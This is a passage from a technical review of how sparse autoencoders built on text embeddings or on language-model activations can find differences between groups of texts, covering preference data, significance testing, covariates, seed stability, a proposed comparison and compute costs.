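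The SAE method handled length poorly in the Qwen comparison, as it did in the search for brief answers. It did not report that the average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68. An analyst should compare token counts before looking at any latents.

Neither method found that the Gemma model assumed its user was female. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it.

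These results weaken the claim that SAEs find larger differences than language models do. Jiang and colleagues may have used weaker baselines, but the studies also used different models, prompts and measures. The lower cost of SAEs is a separate advantage that none of the five measures covers. Kempf and colleagues recommend SAEs for specific tokens and formatting, and language models for broader changes such as tone and length. They didn't test an embedding SAE.

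### Paired answers and text embeddings

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart for embeddings. It studies preference data, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train language models on these choices, often without knowing which properties of an answer people prefer.

The method, WIMHF, embeds both answers with text-embedding-3-small, subtracts one vector from the other, and trains an SAE on the differences. HypotheSAEs instead encodes headlines first and then subtracts their codes. Subtracting first should remove much of the answers' shared subject before training and leave more of the dictionary to represent how they differ.

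Each dataset gets its own SAE with only 32 latents, of which an average of 4 are active per pair. Larger dictionaries gave more redundant latents and hardly improved predictions. Unlike the latents described so far, those of this SAE can be negative. A positive value means the first answer has more of the property, and a negative value means the second does.

GPT-5 labels each latent from five pairs with large values. A smaller model then reads 300 held-out pairs and marks which answer has more of the labelled property. WIMHF keeps the latent only if these marks correlate significantly with its values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each latent *z<sub>j</sub>* relates to the probability that people prefer the first answer:

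$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma x)$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and *x* is the difference in length between the two answers. Without *x*, any property that is more common in long answers could look popular just because people like long answers.

Movva, Milli and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the change in an answer's probability of winning when it has the property, with length held constant.

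| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

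The first and third rows conflict, so a developer who mixes these two datasets trains on contradictory signals about refusals. In the last row, the label and coefficient alone don't show why annotators disliked mentions of sustainability, but the examples suggest it was because the prompts had nothing to do with it. Political opposition is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment describe themselves as politically centre or left.

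One experiment tested whether the refusal latent identifies examples that matter for training a reward model, which learns to score answers as people would. The researchers took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values for this latent, swapped the winner and loser in each, and then trained the model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly.

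When predicting preferences, the embedding SAE's codes achieved 84% of the raw embeddings' improvement over chance. WIMHF also found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as a method based on prompting a language model. These comparisons don't show how an activation SAE would perform on the same pairs.

An analyst could use the same design to compare two models by pairing their answers. The order within each pair should be random, because if one model's answer always came first, the SAE's offset could absorb the average difference between the models, which is what the analyst wants to find.

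### Testing on new texts or with a fixed dictionary

Ranking thousands of latents selects those whose differences happen to be large in the texts at hand, so measuring the differences on the same texts overstates how large they are in general. The judge in the procedure of Jiang and colleagues corrects wrong labels, but it doesn't correct this overstatement because it reads the same answers that produced the ranking. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 46 points in 1,000 answers, but it could explain a difference of a few points.

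One solution is to hold out some of the texts for testing. HypotheSAEs does this because it trains its dictionary and selects latents on the study corpus. It tests 20 hypotheses, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 20, giving 0.0025. This keeps the probability of one or more false findings at or below 5%.

The alternative is to train the dictionary beforehand on an external corpus and test every latent. The analyst can then use all the texts, because they did not influence the choice of hypotheses. But this requires many more tests. At a threshold of 0.05, testing 65,536 latents would produce about 3,277 false findings even if the groups did not differ. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076.

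The stricter threshold is easier to meet than it looks. The table assumes a standard two-sided test and a latent active in about 10% of texts.

| Design | Threshold | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| One test, 1,000 texts per group | 0.05 | 2.6 points |
| 20 tests, 1,000 texts per group | 0.0025 | 4.1 points |
| 20 tests, half of the texts held out (500 per group) | 0.0025 | 5.7 points |
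| 65,536 tests, 1,000 texts per group | 0.00000076 | 6.6 points |

The third and fourth rows are the realistic options for an analyst with 1,000 texts per group. Holding out half of the texts lets slightly smaller differences pass the test, but only if the analyst picks the right 20 hypotheses from the first half. Testing everything doesn't limit the number of findings to 20.

When two models answer the same prompts, the test should compare their answers prompt by prompt. Suppose a latent is active only in the first model's answer for 80 prompts and only in the second's for 40. If the models did not differ, each of these 120 prompts would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.0003. That is below the significance threshold for 20 tests but above the one for 65,536.

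Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary because it does not account for correlations between latents. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Jacob Carlson replaces it with a method that accounts for them and controls the probability of making *k* or more false findings, where the analyst chooses *k*. Setting *k* = 1 gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, while with *k* = 5 the analyst accepts up to four false findings in exchange for more true ones.

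The method sets its threshold by simulation. It gives each text a random weight that averages zero, multiplies the text's contribution to each latent's estimated effect by this weight, and adds up the results for each latent. This produces effects that are only noise but have the same correlations as the real ones. The method then records the *k*-th largest effect and repeats the process many times. The threshold is the value that the *k*-th largest effect exceeds in only 5% of the simulations. Further rounds can add findings by taking into account the hypotheses already rejected.

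Carlson applied this to a published experiment on beliefs about inflation. Some participants read an account in which an expert blamed rising prices on pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day, participants explained inflation in their own words. Carlson used a ready-made SAE for a Gemma model to turn 758 responses into codes, then dropped the latents that never activated. This left 5,420 latents to test, about seven times the number of responses.

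| Method | Latents with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 97 |
| Simulation, *k* = 1 | 106 |
| Simulation, *k* = 5 | 162 |

Most of the gain comes from tolerating a few false findings rather than from using the correlations. With *k* = 5, the analyst can be fairly confident that at least 158 of the 162 effects are real. Many of the latents have similar labels, though, so they represent fewer than 162 separate ideas.

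The results matched the original study's main finding. Its researchers coded the responses by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 points. A latent for words such as "consumer" and "demand" rose by almost as much. Carlson also found effects that the original researchers had missed, including fewer mentions of the war in Ukraine and more of greed.

The guarantee is proven only for small *k*, and the theory gives no cutoff. For experiments, Carlson suggests checking the choice of *k* by randomly assigning the texts to fake treatment groups and running the whole procedure. Every finding is then false, so if there are many more than *k* findings, the chosen *k* is too large.

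A fixed dictionary still needs held-out texts for testing labels. Carlson writes labels from some responses and scores them on others, and describes a finding as well interpreted if the label predicts the latent's activity with more than 75% accuracy. This threshold is easy to meet when a concept is rare. If a latent is active in 5% of responses, a label that fits no responses at all is still 95% accurate. Precision and recall would expose such a label, but Carlson defines them without reporting them for these findings.

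A dictionary trained on a separate corpus makes very small studies possible. Carlson also compared emails by professionals with and without access to ChatGPT. With only 138 emails, he found 128 significant latents, including several for the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". An SAE trained on 138 embeddings would have had little chance of learning such detail. The advantage comes from the separate training corpus rather than from using activations, so the statistical method would work equally well with an embedding SAE trained the same way.

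### Controlling for other differences between the groups

A real difference between groups can have an uninteresting cause. Suppose a latent for national parks is active in 40% of speeches by politicians from western states and 5% of other speeches, regardless of party. If 80% of one party's speeches come from the west and 20% of the other's, the latent will be active in 33% of the first party's speeches and 12% of the second's. The latent predicts party well and no significance test would remove it, although it only reflects geography.

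*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* changes how HypotheSAEs selects latents so that it takes such factors, or covariates, into account. In the first of its two methods, Xu, Liu and Ai divide the texts into groups by covariate, here western and other states. From each latent value and each outcome, they subtract the average for the text's group:

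$$\tilde{z}_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar{z}_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}^{(g_i)}$$

The method then fits the lasso to what remains. The national parks latent no longer predicts anything, because within each group it is equally common in both parties. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups, so that larger topics don't obscure a difference within a rare one.

This fails if a difference changes direction. If one party discussed a topic more before 2011 and the other discussed it more afterwards, the average difference can be zero. The second method therefore adds the product of each latent and each covariate to the regression, so a latent can have a different effect in each period. This greatly increases the number of columns, many of which are almost entirely zero.

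Xu, Liu and Ai tested both methods on summaries of bills in Congress, which they arranged so that the true differences were known. The table shows the F1 score between the true and recovered differences.

| Situation | Ordinary lasso | Subtracting averages and reweighting | Adding products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of interest are scarce in one group | 0.23 | **0.53** | 0.21 |
| Differences change direction over time | 0.36 | 0.34 | **0.58** |

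Each method helps only in the situation it was designed for, so an analyst has to consider beforehand whether a reversal is plausible. A language model that was shown the covariates and asked directly for hypotheses did worse than the ordinary lasso in both situations.

Experts then rated hypotheses about real speeches in Congress and transcripts of maths lessons. Hypotheses found only by the first method averaged 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those found only by the ordinary lasso averaged 2.5. In the maths lessons, the new hypotheses were more about teaching and less about keeping order. But each average covers only five hypotheses, with two raters per dataset, so this is weak evidence of a general improvement.

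Both methods work on a finished table of codes, so they should apply to activation SAEs as well. Text length is an obvious covariate for maximum-pooled codes. Neither method can correct for a factor the analyst didn't include, and dividing the texts by too many factors leaves groups too small to compare.

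## Comparing the two sources fairly and choosing one

No published study appears to have trained an embedding SAE and an activation SAE on the same natural corpus to find out which source works better. The closest is an experiment by Zhang and McCoy, who used SAEs to test a theory of how models represent sentences.

### The closest published comparison

Zhang and McCoy used the 29,645 artificial sentences described earlier, such as "the actor will see the chef". They trained TopK SAEs on the sentences' embeddings from three embedding models, and others on the final-layer activations of three language models, taken at the full stop.

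The sentences contain 159 known concepts, each a word in a grammatical role, such as "actor" as the subject. Feature quality is the probability that a concept's latent is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so 50% is chance. Zhang and McCoy also trained supervised SAEs, which have an extra loss that ties latents to the known concepts.

| Model | Source | Variance explained (TopK) | Feature quality (TopK) | Feature quality (supervised) |
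|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 98.0% | 72.5% | 100.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 98.9% | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 97.9% | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Activation | 97.1% | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | Activation | 98.4% | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Activation | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.5% |

All three activation SAEs had higher feature quality than any of the three embedding SAEs, although both kinds reconstructed their inputs about equally well. The supervised scores are high in every case, so the embeddings do contain the concepts, but the embedding SAEs, which were trained without supervision, learned reliable latents for fewer of them than the activation SAEs did.

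The two Qwen3 models are the best match because they come from the same family and are about the same size. If a latent never activates on sentences without the concept, its quality is 50% plus half the percentage of sentences with the concept that activate it. On that assumption, the average latent activated on 62% of sentences with the concept for the embedding model and 88% for the language model.

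These results are weak evidence about real collections. Every concept is a single word, so the test doesn't cover topic, tone or format. Both kinds of SAE also received one vector per sentence, so the test didn't involve taking a maximum over tokens. The score also barely tests whether a latent distinguishes grammatical roles. A latent that detects "actor" in any role would score about 99% at detecting it as the subject, because "actor" is the object in only 1.3% of the other sentences.

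Other studies come close to comparing the two sources directly. Girrbach and Akata built topic models on embedding SAEs, and *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) built them on activation SAEs. The 2025 paper describes the embedding method as concurrent work and ranks topic models in a tournament judged by a language model. Girrbach and Akata's coherence scores can't substitute for results from that test. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) applies one SAE method to two encoder-only and five decoder-only models on the same four datasets, but all its vectors are internal activations of text classifiers, not embeddings trained for similarity.

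### How much depends on the random seed

Two SAEs can also differ because their training started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They then matched latents one-to-one between two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

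Two SAEs trained on a small language model, Pythia 160M, with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents, of which each had about 33,000. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and higher values of *k* reduced the overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which is a drawback of TopK, the design most data analysis uses. Unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but some had very good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who can't find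 a concept in one SAE might therefore find it after retraining with another seed.

The instability may matter less than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, but together they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions.

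In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide the best evidence on stability for embeddings. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts from two large embedding models. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method for finding the main directions in data. These experiments varied the dictionary size or the training texts, so they don't measure the effect of the seed alone. The percentages also can't be compared with those for activations, because Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well.

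In the same study, a single latent captured a broad concept well in a small and a very large dictionary, but not in one of intermediate size. This complicates the usual warning that broad concepts split up and disappear in large dictionaries. When the SAE had 512 latents, one latent for the prefix "a" caught at least 88% of the examples for each of four two-letter prefixes. With 2,048 latents, the best latent caught fewer than 40% for three of the four, and with 131,072 it caught at least 93% for all four. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had a higher *k*, so an analyst who is missing a broad concept could try raising *k* before shrinking the dictionary.

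Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also compared the largest SAEs for the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more with those of a latent in the other SAE. At a threshold of 0.5, this rose to 27,000 (21%). Since two embedding SAEs can have mostly different latents, a low overlap between an embedding SAE and an activation SAE would not show that the kind of source caused the difference.

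### A proposal for a matched test

The design below is a proposal. It combines measures from published studies, but nobody has run it as a whole. It trains four kinds of SAE on the same texts:

| | Average the token vectors, then encode | Encode each token, then take the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedding model** | Embedding SAE | Token-level SAE on the encoder |
| **Language model** | SAE on averaged activations | Activation SAE |

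The columns differ in when the tokens are combined, and the rows differ in what the model was trained to do. Suppose the top row scored 0.50 and 0.70 on some measure and the bottom row 0.52 and 0.72. Encoding tokens separately would then account for 0.20 of the 0.22 difference between the usual embedding SAE (0.50) and the usual activation SAE (0.72). Someone who compared only those two SAEs could wrongly attribute the whole difference to the language model.

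Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B would suit this test because they are similar in size and share an origin. Researchers should take vectors from the same layer of both models and average them in the same way. If the embedding model normally produces its vector differently, that vector should be a fifth condition, because analysts use that one. All SAEs should have the same dictionary size, and the same models should write and judge the labels for all of them.

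Sparsity is harder to equalise because *k* applies to each input vector. With *k* = 32, a text averaged into one vector has at most 32 active latents, while a text of 500 separately encoded tokens can have thousands. One solution is to divide each latent by its highest value in the training texts and keep only the 32 largest results per text. The test should also include the full codes, because trimming may remove details that token-level codes capture well.

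The amount of training data raises a similar problem. From 100,000 texts of 500 tokens each, an SAE gets 100,000 vectors if the token vectors are averaged over each text, or 50 million if they are kept separate. Training another SAE on one random token vector per text would show how much of any difference comes from having more vectors.

Four measures would cover most of what analysts need:

- **Planted concepts.** Researchers add texts with a known subject, tone, format or one-sentence detail, at several frequencies and text lengths. They then score the best latent for each concept, as Shen did with concepts marked by experts.
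- **Held-out prediction.** The HypotheSAEs procedure selects and labels 20 latents from each set of codes, and the labelled concepts then predict an outcome in new texts.
- **Label fidelity.** A judge applies each label to whole texts, including texts that activate the latent weakly. Shen also uses a test in the opposite direction. A language model writes five passages from a label, and the score is how well the latent's activation separates them from passages written for other labels. Random directions should go through the same tests as a control.
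- **Prediction of each code from the other.** Classifiers predict every latent of one SAE from the whole code of the other, in both directions. Jiang and colleagues tested only one direction, and they predicted activation latents from dense embeddings.

Each of the four conditions needs several seeds, say five. If the F1 for planted concepts varies from 0.60 to 0.70 between seeds, a gap of 0.05 between two sources could come from the choice of seeds alone. The seeds also give a baseline for the last measure. Two SAEs trained on the same source with different seeds will not predict each other perfectly, so the comparison should measure how much worse the prediction gets when the source changes.

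### When simpler methods do better

For some tasks, the analyst doesn't need an SAE of either kind. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. They tested whether SAE codes helped to train classifiers on a language model's activations at the last token. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B. The SAE method fitted a logistic regression to the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 latents. Five standard methods, including logistic regression, used the dense activations directly.

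The researchers tested whether an analyst would benefit from having the SAE method available. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with the SAE method among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE method had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. Including it gave no average improvement with few training examples or with unbalanced classes. In a direct comparison on mislabelled training data, the SAE method did worse than logistic regression on dense activations.

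SAE codes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. In one such task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" and used eight latents, including one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score a little.

This study compares activation SAE codes with the dense activations they came from, so it doesn't show which kind of SAE is better. But part of the explanation applies to both kinds: an SAE's code can't contain more information than the dense vector it was computed from, and it usually contains less.

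Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper that such results concern known concepts, which the analyst specifies beforehand. In a second evaluation they describe, four simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, detected 500 specified concepts better than an SAE did. In discovery, the analyst finds the concept through the analysis, though it may be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not know beforehand that it predicts clicks on headlines.

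Errors in the sparse code also do less harm in discovery. A latent for surprise that misses a third of surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead the analyst to the idea. A language model can then label every headline for surprise directly, so the analyst no longer needs the latent.

The distinction explains the negative results well, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. The main positive example for text data, HypotheSAEs, comes from the same five researchers who drew the distinction. When Kempf and colleagues compared models, a well-designed language-model method discovered differences about as well as an SAE did. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers may consider tasks with known concepts more important, and that SAEs are becoming more competitive at these tasks, especially when cost matters.

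### What each source costs to run

A language model or encoder needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. This leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which adds little for short texts. For 100,000 texts of 500 tokens, or 50 million tokens, a reader with 70 billion parameters needs

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{7}) = 7 \times 10^{18}$$

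operations. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters needs 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which is less than a hundredth as many. The times in the table assume 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a plausible rate for one modern data-centre graphics card. The 70B model needs more than one card to fit in memory, so its times are card-hours.

| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Embed all texts with a 0.6B encoder | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.5 minutes |
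| Read all texts with an 8B model | 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 33 minutes |
| Read all texts with a 70B model, stopping after 50 of 80 layers | 4.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3 hours |
| Read all texts with a 70B model, all layers | 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 4.9 hours |
| Check all texts for 20 known concepts, one at a time, with an 8B judge | 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 11 hours |
| Collect 8 billion activation vectors from a 70B model to train a new SAE | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 32 days |

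Running the SAE also takes computation. The Goodfire SAE's encoder multiplies each activation by about 540 million weights. This takes 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations for all tokens, almost as many as the small encoder's entire run. An embedding SAE with 1,024 latents processes only one vector per text, so it needs only 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, which is negligible.

Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation that their activation codes take more computation than dense embeddings. Most of the extra computation comes from the size of the reader. An 8B embedding model needs about as many operations as an 8B reader, and on unfamiliar texts the 8B reader's labels were about as reliable as the 70B reader's. Many projects can also manage a few card-hours, but training a new SAE for a large reader takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Both sources need language-model calls for labelling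 and checking, which made up much of the measured cost of HypotheSAEs.

The choice also depends on how many concepts need checking. Checking one known concept with an 8B judge takes about a ninth of the operations of a full pass through the 70B reader. For one or two known concepts, direct annotation with the judge needs less compute and is usually more accurate. Beyond about nine concepts, the reader needs less compute, and it also covers thousands of concepts that nobody thought to check.

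### Which source for which question

In the table, "neither" means the analyst needs no SAE. Where the table lists an activation SAE, published results usually show it outperforming dense embeddings or language-model prompting, but an embedding SAE might do as well.

| Question | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts in thousands of reviews, headlines or speeches predict an outcome? | Embedding SAE | HypotheSAEs did well on this task at low cost. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* adds control variables. |
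| What subjects does a large collection cover? | Embedding SAE | Embeddings represent subjects strongly, and Girrbach and Akata can merge the latents into any number of topics. Unfiltered activation codes can group texts by wording instead. |
| What distinguishes two groups of only a few hundred texts? | Ready-made activation SAE | The collection is too small to train an SAE. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* avoids this by using one trained on other text. A ready-made embedding SAE could also work. |
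| How do two models' answers differ in wording or format? | Activation SAE | It can pick up symbols and phrases that take up few tokens. For tone and length, Kempf and colleagues recommend a language model. |
| Where in a long text does a concept occur? | Activation SAE | Each value comes from a particular token. An embedding SAE can only locate a concept through repeated deletions. |
| Which texts have a property such as mixed languages or repetition? | Activation SAE plus dense embeddings | The combined ranking did best on five of the six datasets of Jiang and colleagues. |
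| What might an open-ended audit have missed? | Both | Different SAEs learn different latents, so a second source or seed may reveal more. Nobody has measured how much the second source adds. |
| Why did a dense retriever rank one document above another? | Embedding SAE on that retriever | The ranking depends on these vectors, so the analyst can calculate each latent's contribution. |
| Does a language model use a concept internally? | Activation SAE on that same model | The codes must come from the subject model, and the analyst must change the latent and observe the effect. |
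| Does a chatbot treat messages with spelling mistakes differently? | Neither | Sending corrected and uncorrected versions of the same message tests this directly. |
| Which texts contain a concept that the analyst can already describe? | Neither | A classifier on dense vectors or a language model usually detects it better, as Kantamneni and colleagues found for classifiers. |
| Are the answers getting shorter, or does a fixed phrase appear more often? | Neither | A simple count is exact and costs almost nothing. |
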